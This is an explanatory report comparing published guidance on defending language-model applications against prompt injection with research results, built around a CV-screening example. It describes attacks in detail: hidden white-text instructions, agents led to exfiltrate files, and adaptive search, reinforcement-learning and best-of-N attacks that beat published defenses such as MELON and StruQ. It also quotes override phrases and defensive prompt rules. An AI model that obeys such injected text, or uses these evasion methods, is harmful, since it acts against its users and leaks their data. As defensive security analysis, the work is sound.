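# Prompt injection defense: practitioner guidance compared with the research evidence

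## What is prompt injection, and why is it hard to prevent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Text that the attacker places in the model's input makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The attack consists of ordinary writing, so it requires no malware or programming skill. OWASP, a foundation that ranks common security flaws in software, puts prompt injection first on its 2025 list of risks for applications that use language models.

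The open-source developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside had posted examples of it. Goodside had asked GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt instead, which GPT-3 did. In the first attempt to stop the attack by rewording the prompt, Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks and told the model not to fall for them, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

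Suppose an employer uses an assistant built on a language model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate adds a line in white text on the white page, telling the reader to ignore earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter who opens the file doesn't see the line, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the text. Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield* that such text must survive extraction from the file and stay invisible on the page. White text and zero-size text both meet these requirements.

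Candidates do try this. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs held by the recruitment-software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for hidden text meant to sway automated screening. More than 90% of those contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, not instructions. That trick is older than the language models, and the researchers found it in CVs from 2019. Roughly 140 CVs, or 0.07% of the total, contained hidden instructions, which are prompt injection in the strict sense. The researchers don't know how many of these worked, because they had no record of the hiring decisions and chose not to run attacks on live systems.

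### One sequence of tokens

The white line can work because of how the assistant puts its input together. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation, the developer has told the model to score each candidate from 0 to 100 on skills and experience. The recruiter adds a request to assess this applicant. The program then extracts the text from the PDF without its colour or font size, so the white line now looks like the lines above and below it. The program joins the system prompt, the request and the PDF text, and splits the result into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model handles as numbers. The model receives a single sequence of numbers, calculates which token is likely to come next, and repeats the calculation until it has written an assessment.

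Developers rarely see the joining happen, because the usual programming interfaces offer separate fields for the system prompt, the user's message and the model's replies. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a popular software library for running models, explains that the library converts these fields into a single sequence, often with special control tokens to show where each speaker's turn starts. Two chat models that share the same base model, Mistral-7B, mark the user's turn with different tokens. The markers are conventions that each model learned in training, and how strongly they affect the model depends on that training.

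Documents and search results also enter the same input stream. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes applications that join several inputs into one stream and a model that cannot tell which part came from which source. This description still holds for agents, which are models that can call tools such as email or a web browser. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an agent reads tool output into the same stream that carries its system prompt and role markers.

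Models don't reliably treat the markers as binding. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that how text sounded outweighed how it was marked in the four open models they tested. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for a system message, a user message, a tool result and so on, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded the passage. Because the wording never changed, the classifier could only learn the marker's effect on that activity. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside the marker for tool results. Across the four models, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%.

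Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues planted a command in web pages that an agent had to summarize, telling it to send a private file to an outside server. They varied only the words that introduced the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time in the group where the classifier rated the command least like a user's, and 70% of the time in the group where it rated the command most like a user's. The four models they probed have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. Still, the result fits the CV case, because the hidden line reads like a recruiter's order and resemblance to a user's command seems to be what matters.

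It also explains why putting the CV inside tags, with a note that everything between them is only data, doesn't reliably prevent injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Barach is more hopeful, and defines the vulnerability as candidate text ending up in the instruction region of the prompt, which the tags would prevent. But the screening model in Barach's benchmark is a simulation that obeys only text outside the tags, and a real model has no such rule built in.

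### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies prompt injection by the attacker's position. In direct injection, the attacker is the main user of the system and types instructions that the application appends to the developer's more trusted ones. In indirect injection, the attacker controls a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model processes later. The CV is an indirect injection because the candidate never uses the assistant. It would be direct if the candidate typed the same instruction into a chat window on the employer's careers page.

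This difference affects who is harmed. A direct attacker misuses a system they are already talking to. In the CV example, the user is a recruiter who has done nothing wrong, and the assistant may be using the recruiter's permissions. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a warning from Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, that once an agent has tools, a successful injection can set off a chain of real actions, where before it produced only a bad answer. An assistant that can send email could invite the candidate to an interview or forward the other applicants' files.

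Jailbreaking, a term many people use interchangeably with prompt injection, means getting a model past the safety training or filters that its maker built in, for instance so that it explains how to make a weapon. Willison (2024), in a test quoted by maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text with untrusted text. The distinction matters because a filter for harmful subject matter would miss the hidden line in the CV. Approving a candidate for interview is an innocent thing for a recruiting assistant to do.

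Official sources have not distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection consistently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison criticized an earlier edition of NIST's report for treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks", but it also describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt, and a single message can be both. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* keeps the two separate. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes jailbreaking as an attempt to reach the model's internal workings, although a jailbreak usually arrives as text and needs no such access.

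The name "prompt injection" was meant to recall SQL injection. Willison (2025) suggests in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that the confusion over the term arose because people who had never heard of SQL injection took it to mean putting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection does not

Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years. Suppose the employer's website looks up applicants by name, and a carelessly written program inserts whatever the visitor types directly into a query. A visitor can type a quotation mark to end the name early, then add a command to delete a table. The database cannot distinguish the visitor's text from the rest of the query, so it runs the command.

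Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the query with a placeholder for the name and passes the name separately. What the visitor types can't change the query's structure, so the database searches for a name full of SQL commands as it would for any other name, and finds no match. Because the fix doesn't rely on recognizing attacks, it also works against commands no one has thought of yet.

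In September 2022 Willison hoped for something similar, an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. An OpenAI model of the time already accepted an instruction and an input as separate parameters, but injections through the input still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to beat SQL injection but not how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the original post saying that parameterized prompts looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

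The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the fullest version of the argument on 8 December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C had noticed that security professionals with a background in web applications kept assuming the two attacks were alike. In both, a system executes data as if it were an instruction. But a database engine carries out instructions and only stores or compares data, and a parameterized query enforces that existing difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce because, in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer instructions, marking the data and scanning for attacks all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

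David C therefore proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone can trick into using privileges they don't have themselves. The recruiting assistant fits this description because it can move an applicant to the interview stage, and an applicant who can't do that directly can use the white line to trick the assistant into doing it. Engineers can normally repair a confused deputy, for example by making the program check whom it is acting for. A language model can't make that check reliably because it receives the order and the document as the same kind of input, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can still lower the chance of a successful attack and limit the damage, but some uses may be too sensitive for the remaining risk.

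David C says only that prompt injection may well never have a complete remedy, and the argument applies to current models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists several ideas for separating instructions from data, including blocks of data that the model cannot execute and external policy engines that decide which content may authorize an action. Ye and colleagues think a robust defense would need role boundaries that persist in the model's internal representations, but they leave open how to train them. Someone may find a way, but in June 2026 Fogel still described the problem as unsolved, for the same reason the others give, which is that the model processes everything as one sequence and has no dependable way to enforce privileges within it. Anyone deploying a recruiting assistant now has to plan on that basis.

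### How researchers measure a defense

While parameterized queries prevent a whole class of SQL injection attacks, prompt injection defenses that rely on prompt instructions or filters work only some of the time, and studies report their effectiveness as rates.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate therefore depends on how the goal is defined. Barach counts an attack on a CV as successful if the model obeys the hidden instruction, if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100 over the same CV without the hidden text, or if the verdict moves up to the most favourable class. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes success from detection, because a detector can correctly report an injected instruction without establishing that the instruction controls the model's response. The 1%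 that Zhang and colleagues found is a rate of injections detected in documents, so it does not measure success.

A static test runs a defense against a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense, for example by rewording a hidden instruction until it gets through. Static and adaptive tests can give very different results. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarizes a study in which Milad Nasr and 13 co-authors attacked 12 published defenses adaptively. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

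Some defenses may not need to assume the most capable attacker. A job applicant usually sends one CV and never sees the score, so they get little feedback for improving an attack. Zhang and colleagues found only plain, human-readable instructions in the hidden texts they studied, not the machine-optimized strings that researchers use. They argue that detectors built for crude attacks remain useful in practice. But this holds only while attackers keep using crude methods. An applicant can test hidden text at home against a commercial model, and someone trying to steal a company's email has much more reason to keep trying than someone who wants an interview.

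The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly flags. In recruitment, each false positive puts an honest applicant under suspicion. Zhang and colleagues found several innocent causes, including decorative text in the background colour and fragments of watermarks left by file converters. Even a low rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 applicants cheat by hiding text in their CVs and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 99 honest applicants, about as many as there are cheats.

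Security bodies, vendors and consultancies have published a lot of advice for developers, much of it about how to word prompts and filter text. Researchers have tested many of the same measures. This report compares the guides' recommendations with the test results, especially those from tests where attackers adapt to the defenses.

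## What do the most widely used guides tell developers to do?

OWASP's list of risks is among the most widely read sources of advice on prompt injection. Its newest edition passed 10,000 downloads within 48 hours, according to a press release from OWASP (2026). The edition before it has had longer to spread, and most other guides resemble it. In the first entry of that older list, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, developers find seven measures:

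1. State the model's role, abilities and limits in the system prompt, keep it to specific tasks, and tell it to ignore attempts to change its core instructions.
2. Specify an output format, ask for reasoning and sources, and use ordinary code to check that the output fits the format.
3. Filter inputs and outputs, with rules for sensitive categories, string checks for forbidden content, and checks that an answer is relevant and rests on the documents supplied.
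4. Give the model the least access that its task needs, and handle connections to other services in code instead of handing them to the model.
5. Require a person's approval for high-risk actions.
6. Separate untrusted external content and mark it clearly.
7. Run simulated attacks, treating the model as an untrusted user.

OWASP offers these as ways to reduce the impact of an attack and warns that "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention". It attributes this uncertainty to the randomness in how models work, which is a weaker explanation than the one David C gave for the NCSC. A developer can turn the randomness down to zero with the temperature setting, but the instructions and data will still reach the model as one sequence.

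OWASP (2026) published a successor to the 2025 list, which contains the seven measures, on 3 August 2026. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, dates the 2025 list to 18 November 2024. OWASP still ranks prompt injection first but now puts more weight on the system around the model.

OWASP also maintains a more practical document, the *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, with sample prompts and code that developers can paste into an application. It is undated, but it cites a paper from June 2025, so at least part of the text is that recent.

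Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, has two guides. *Prompt engineering best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks on modern LLMs* (Cui, Ivanovic and Stuart, 2024) is the older one, and in November 2025 it still carried its original date of March 2024. The other, *Prompt injection security*, is a page in the manual for Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, and was online in June 2026.

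Google advises app developers in Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, which was online in March 2026. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks*, by staff editor Matthew Kosinski, was online in June 2026. David C's post of 8 December 2025 gives practical advice as well as the argument about SQL injection.

### The measures side by side

The recommendations fall into four groups: the wording of the prompt, the filtering of text, the choice of model, and limits on what the system can do. For the recruiting assistant, a developer could tell the model that a CV is only data, delete suspicious lines before the model reads them, or switch to a model that resists injections better. These three measures aim to keep the model from following the hidden line, while a limit restricts what the assistant can do if the model follows it anyway. For example, if moving anyone to the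 interview stage requires a recruiter's approval, the assistant can't advance the candidate on its own, even if the hidden line fools the model.

| Measure | OWASP, LLM01:2025 | OWASP, cheat sheet | AWS, Bedrock page | Android Developers | IBM | David C, NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: fix the model's role or scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but breakable | – |
| Wording: mark untrusted text | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, but breakable | Can help |
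| Wording: repeat instructions | – | – | – | – | Yes, but breakable | – |
| Filtering: screen input for suspicious text | Yes | Yes, but beatable | Yes | Word lists are brittle | Yes, but evadable | Wary of block lists |
| Filtering: use a model as a detector | – | – | Yes | – | Yes, but can be fooled | – |
| Filtering: check output | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, but error-prone | – |
| Model: use a newer one | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
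| Limits: least privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the priority |
| Limits: human approval | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, but laborious | – |

A dash means the guide does not recommend the measure. The guide by Cui and colleagues has no column because it is about prompt templates, which belong to the first group.

Testing and monitoring don't belong to any of the four groups, because neither stops an injection by itself. OWASP, AWS and Android Developers tell developers to attack their own systems regularly. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may reveal the early attempts. Logging should work better against someone who keeps probing a company's email assistant than against an applicant who sends one CV.

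### Wording of the prompt

Everyone in the table except David C recommends stating the model's role or scope. Android Developers call this a job description and, in their sample, tell the model to help with the app's features and avoid personal information and other topics. AWS asks developers to define what an agent can and cannot do. As variations, IBM suggests repeating the same instruction several times and adding "self-reminders", extra sentences that urge the model to behave responsibly.

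Cui and colleagues expect the most from prompt wording. They promise that "a small number of brief but effective guardrails in the prompt template" will significantly improve security against common attack patterns, keep accuracy high on harmless queries, and hold down the cost of running the model. They give no figures for these claims in their introduction, but they do say there that developers must tailor the guardrails to each model. This matters because the guide dates from early 2024, and the models its first readers used have since been replaced several times.

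The sample system prompt in OWASP's cheat sheet has five security rules, including never to follow instructions in user input and to treat that input as data. These two rules make sense for an application that only processes text, such as a translator, but much less sense for an assistant. When a recruiter asks an assistant to assess an applicant's CV, the request is user input that the model should follow. The model should distrust the CV, but the template has no separate place for it. Android Developers' guidance handles this better, with one pair of tags for what the user types and another for outside material such as a web page.

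Another of the five rules forbids the model from revealing its instructions. Under OWASP's newer advice, this rule has little value as a security measure. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, quotes OWASP telling practitioners to assume that attackers can discover anything in the model's hidden context and to keep no secrets there. In January 2025, rharang, a contributor to an earlier edition of the list, had made the point more bluntly in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, writing that system prompts are "basically public" and that all security controls belong outside the model. rharang also called OWASP's measures against prompt injection reasonable, so the objection was to relying on the prompt rather than to writing it carefully.

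Five of the six guides in the table favour marking untrusted text, with different degrees of confidence. Android Developers recommends wrapping the text in unique delimiters and escaping those characters inside it, so that an attacker can't close the delimited section early and continue outside it. IBM recommends a filter for the same purpose, but also describes two ways around the delimiters that don't require the attacker to type them. An attacker can trick the model into revealing its prompt and then copy the prompt's style, or can write text that makes the original task look finished, so that the model may start another.

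David C makes the most modest claim, that putting outside content within XML tags "can help". The claim appears after the advice on design, under a heading about making attacks harder. David C and OWASP both recommend delimiters, but David C would not let a system's safety depend on them. A developer who reads only the table could miss this difference.

### Filtering of text

The guides disagree most openly about block lists, which filter out known attack phrases. OWASP's cheat sheet includes code for one, and the first phrase it blocks is an order to ignore previous instructions. David C uses almost the same phrase to show why developers shouldn't rely on block lists, since an attacker can reword it in endless ways. Android Developers call "bad word" lists brittle and prefer to escape delimiters. OWASP's 2025 list recommends string checks without any such warning.

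OWASP's cheat sheet includes evidence against some of its own advice. It warns that attackers can systematically defeat content filters by trying enough variations, and that limiting the number of requests only raises the attacker's costs. OWASP bases this on a study by Hughes and colleagues of "best-of-N" attacks, in which a program generates random variations of a request, such as changes to capital letters or spacing, until one gets through. With enough attempts, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. The success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, following a power law.

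Those figures come from jailbreaking, so they don't measure how often a hidden instruction in a document takes over an assistant. The reasoning also applies to filters, because an attacker who can retry freely needs only one variation that the filter misses. OWASP concludes that robust protection against persistent attackers may require a fundamentally different architecture, but this comes later in the cheat sheet than the filter, so a developer who copies the filter may not see it.

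AWS tells Bedrock customers to validate and sanitize all user input, including by "removing or escaping special characters". This is standard advice against SQL injection, but the hidden line in a CV needs no special characters, so this step would not remove it. IBM explains that a form can require a ten-digit phone number, but a strict format would defeat the purpose of an application built on a language model, which accepts almost any text. IBM suggests checking instead for unusually long inputs and for text that resembles the system prompt or earlier attacks. It warns that such filters miss new or well-disguised injections and can block innocent users.

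Both AWS and IBM recommend using a second model to detect injections. AWS's Bedrock agents all come with an optional preliminary prompt that has a model check whether the user's input is safe to process, and AWS also sells a filter called Guardrails. IBM points out a flaw that AWS's page doesn't mention. The detector is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to write one text that fools both models.

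Checking the output is less controversial, and OWASP, Android Developers and IBM all recommend some form of it. A format check works best when the attack produces something out of place, such as code in a summary. It gives the recruiter little protection, because a score of 95 out of 100 has a valid format even if the hidden line caused the assistant to award it.

### Choice of model

Only IBM treats the choice of model as a defense. It compares a newer model to a software patch and says, without giving a source or figure, that GPT-4, for example, is less susceptible to prompt injection than GPT-3.5. IBM used this example in December 2025 and still used it in June 2026, long after OpenAI had replaced both models.

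The analogy with patching is also doubtful. A patch removes a known flaw, so the old attack fails every time afterwards. A newer model may obey fewer injected instructions, but IBM says in the same article that the only way to prevent prompt injection is to avoid language models entirely.

AWS notes that newer models distinguish between system and user prompts, but gives this as a reason to write a system prompt, not to change models. OWASP cautions in its 2025 entry that fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) does not fully remove the vulnerability. None of the guides gives developers a way to compare two current models.

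### Limits on what the system can do

Least privilege is the only measure that every guide in the table recommends, though with very different emphasis. OWASP's 2025 entry lists it fourth, after the role statement, the output format and the filters. AWS mentions it in half a sentence on secure coding. Android Developers advises, for example, that even if an app has permission to read the user's contacts, the developer should give the model only a tool that looks up one contact by name, not the whole list.

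David C advises developers to concentrate on safeguards that constrain the system's actions and don't involve a language model, because an attacker who controls the model can do anything its tools allow. To decide how much access is too much, David C borrows a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers should have only the tools a stranger could be trusted with.

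An applicant may not move a CV to the interview stage, so under this rule the assistant may not do so either while reading that CV. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from grading the CV, which is its whole job, because applicants may not grade their own CVs. The assistant could still write a summary for the recruiter, who would have to trust it no more than the CV itself. Many employers would probably find that less useful than an automatic ranking. David C seems willing to accept this kind of loss, since the post advises against using a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

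Many guides also recommend human approval. The Android Developers guide recommends a confirmation dialog before the app sends a message, makes a purchase or changes a setting. IBM points out that approval makes the application slower and more laborious to use, and that attackers can trick people into giving it.

OWASP's documents differ on what should trigger the approval. The 2025 list calls for it when the action is risky, as Android Developers does. The cheat sheet's sample code instead scores the words in the request. Terms such as "password" or "admin" add one point, phrases such as "developer mode" add two, and a score of three triggers human review. A hidden line politely requesting an interview would score zero. An employee's question about how to reset the system admin password would score three and have to wait for review.

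The 2026 edition of OWASP's list moves much closer to David C.'s position. The new edition's central recommendation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. Invicti quotes a shorter version, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." In OWASP's press release, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

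According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a security training company, OWASP now recommends checking agents before deployment for Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read a malicious document, collect private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one prevents this attack. The recruiting assistant has all three if it can search other applicants' files and send email. Taking away its email would stop it from leaking those files to an outsider, but the white line could still raise a score because that attack doesn't need to send anything.

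OWASP also changed how it ranks risks, giving the community's vote three-quarters of the weight and incident data one-quarter. It collected 7,714 incidents, mostly from public vulnerability databases, and found enough detail in 6,639 to classify them. Respan and Infosecurity Magazine both report that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

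That could be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, or if victims reported the damage under another heading, such as a data leak. Invicti goes further than OWASP and concludes that low counts mean the defenses are working. The incident data can't show this, because they don't include failed attacks.

### The comparison with SQL injection

AWS and the NCSC disagree about what kind of problem prompt injection is. AWS describes it as an application-level concern "similar to SQL injection" and tells customers to use parameterized queries and avoid joining input into strings. David C of the NCSC called the comparison dangerous in December 2025, but AWS was still making it in June 2026.

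Read charitably, AWS's advice applies to database queries that an application builds from a model's output, which developers should certainly parameterize. IBM recommends parameterizing what the model sends to other software, but considers parameterization "difficult if not impossible" for what goes into many generative AI systems. AWS's page doesn't make this distinction, so a developer could easily conclude that parameterization protects the model too. OWASP agrees with the NCSC and IBM in the 2026 edition of its list. According to Respan, it notes that prompt injection has no clean equivalent to a parameterized query.

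The mistake matters more because AWS's "shared responsibility model" makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection in their applications, while AWS secures the infrastructure. A customer who plans for a problem like SQL injection will expect to eliminate it, but David C wants system owners to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every product and precaution is in place. David C also warns buyers about any product whose makers claim it can "stop" the attack.

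### Evidence behind the advice

The guides shape many applications but cite surprisingly few tests of the measures they recommend. OWASP's 2025 entry ends with 14 references, one of them listed twice. Most document attacks, and OWASP doesn't connect any of them to a particular measure. Two are mainly about defense: a paper on self-reminders for ChatGPT, which deals with jailbreaking, and an article from Kudelski Security on reducing the impact of injections through design. Neither tests all seven measures, or the first one, the role statement, against hidden instructions in documents.

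OWASP's cheat sheet cites more research, but its recommendations don't always match that research. For separating instructions from data, it refers to StruQ, a method from the University of California, Berkeley. In this "structured queries" approach, as IBM describes it, a front end converts the system prompt and the user's data into special formats, and the organization fine-tunes a model to read those formats. OWASP's sample prompt only puts a capitalized heading above each part and adds a warning that the second part is data. An ordinary model hasn't been trained on those headings, so any protection StruQ provides doesn't carry over to the sample. IBM notes that even with the training, an attack called tree-of-attacks is particularly effective against the method. It uses several models to write and refine malicious prompts.

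The cheat sheet also refers readers to OpenAI for details on human oversight, Anthropic for defenses against jailbreaking, and Microsoft for advanced testing. The Microsoft link leads to a blog post from August 2023, before most companies had deployed agents. OWASP's own test is static. It uses a list of about a dozen known attack phrases and scores the share blocked. Several of the phrases closely match the patterns in the sample filter, so a developer who uses both will get a reassuring score that mostly reflects the overlap.

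IBM cites the Berkeley research but gives no source for its claims about self-reminders or repeated instructions. AWS's Bedrock page links only to other AWS documentation, and Android Developers refers readers to further guides.

David C's post relies most directly on research. It links to the study in which Nasr and co-authors broke most of 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, and to work by Hines and colleagues at Microsoft on marking untrusted text. However, the post offers no separate test of plain XML tags. Its design advice cites two papers from 2025. In one, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed one of the first major designs meant to contain an injection instead of detecting it. In the other, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described different architectures for different kinds of application.

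## How do researchers test a defense against an attacker who adapts?

OWASP's cheat sheet tests a filter with about a dozen known attack phrases. Many researchers have also tested defenses against a fixed set of attacks, though a larger one. In AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, an agent does office tasks such as reading email or booking travel, and some of the data it reads contains planted commands. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email. The benchmark comes with ready-made attack texts, and many teams that propose a defense report only how often those texts succeed.

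### Why a static test can mislead

A defense can score well on a static test without doing anything, because the model may already resist the fixed attack text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack text against GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, with no added defense, and the attack never succeeded. When a program kept rewriting the text, the attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

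The attacks used in a test can also overlap with those used to build the defense, as in OWASP's cheat sheet, because developers train detectors and models on known attacks. Researchers in image recognition found years ago that many defenses against doctored images withstood fixed attacks but broke once someone adapted the attack, as *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A later study broke 13 more defenses, although their developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

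*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found other flaws in published evaluations. Berkeley researchers had tested StruQ, their method of training a model on special formats, mainly with one injected command that told the model to print a fixed phrase. They reported a success score of 0.04 out of 1 for an attack that uses the model's internal data to choose its wording. Jia and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on 50 varied pairs of user task and injected task, and it scored 0.80. Because StruQ strips its own special markers from untrusted text, they then adapted the attack to use tokens that the model represents similarly to those markers, which raised the score to 1.00.

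A defense's side effects are also easy to miss. StruQ's developers compared answers from the defended and undefended versions of a model with those of an older model, and both versions beat it about equally often. But when Jia and colleagues compared the two versions directly, the defended one gave the better answer only 21.6% of the time. If the defense hadn't reduced answer quality, that figure would have been about half.

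Some studies of detectors report only the "area under the curve", which measures how well a detector ranks contaminated texts above clean ones. A working detector also needs a threshold for flagging a text. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, scored 0.92 out of 1 for ranking on one benchmark, yet it wrongly flagged 89% of the clean texts.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

The best-known adaptive test is by Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. They released it in October 2025, and the USENIX Security conference published it in 2026. They tested 12 defenses, two on jailbreaking and ten on prompt injection. Three of the defenses rely on the wording of the prompt, three on training the model, four on detectors and two on a secret, such as a key that a model must be able to repeat after reading the suspicious text.

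All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the best attempts and use them to propose better ones. They differ in who or what does the proposing:

- A gradient attack calculates from the model's internal weights which tokens to swap. The researchers consider this method unreliable for language models and used it against only one defense.
- A reinforcement learning attack trains a second model to write injections. It gets five tries in a session and 32 sessions per case, and training shifts its weights toward whatever scored well. The researchers used it against four defenses and gave it the section of each paper that explains how the defense works.
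- A search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and asks a language model to improve on some of them, while another model rates each result from 1 to 10. The researchers used it against the remaining eight defenses, on 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 queries each.
- Human attackers write the texts themselves.

The researchers define three levels of attacker access. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's weights and can observe its internal state. At the middle level, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text. The researchers assume the attacker has plenty of computing power at every level.

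For the human attacks, the researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants planted text in an AgentDojo scenario, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and learned whether the attack had worked. Nobody told them whether a defense was in place. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so people kept refining an attack after it first worked.

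MELON, one of the defenses with a secret, illustrates how an attack adapts. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarize the same data. If both runs make the same tool call, the instruction for that call probably came from the data, so MELON reports an injection. Even when the researchers gave the search attack no information about this method, it succeeded 76% of the time on one model, because it happened to find texts that took effect only in the real run. When they gave it full details of MELON, it soon found a more direct method, a command that applied only if the task was not a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

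The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. These rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers followed each defense's own test procedure where they could. They also left out designs that fix an agent's steps before it reads any outside text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection can't succeed against such a design, so the study provides little evidence about defenses that limit what the agent can do.

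People did better than the programs. The search attack succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while each of those scenarios was beaten by at least one participant. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

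Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, reached a similar conclusion seven months before Nasr and colleagues. They tested eight defenses, including delimiters, written warnings and detectors, and got past each of them in more than half of 100 test cases. Their attacker had the weights of both the agent and the defense, and the agents ran on two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Neither condition is typical of commercial products, so the study is weaker evidence about how these defenses would perform in them.

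### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 21 scenarios. In each of 945 battles, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the defender started each round with no memory of the earlier ones. Attacks succeeded in the first round in 0% of battles against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising.

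Simple probability explains part of why retries are dangerous. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 tries works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63% chance again. The tries can also come from different people. If 100 job applicants each hide a differently worded line in a CV, and each line has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is also about 63%.

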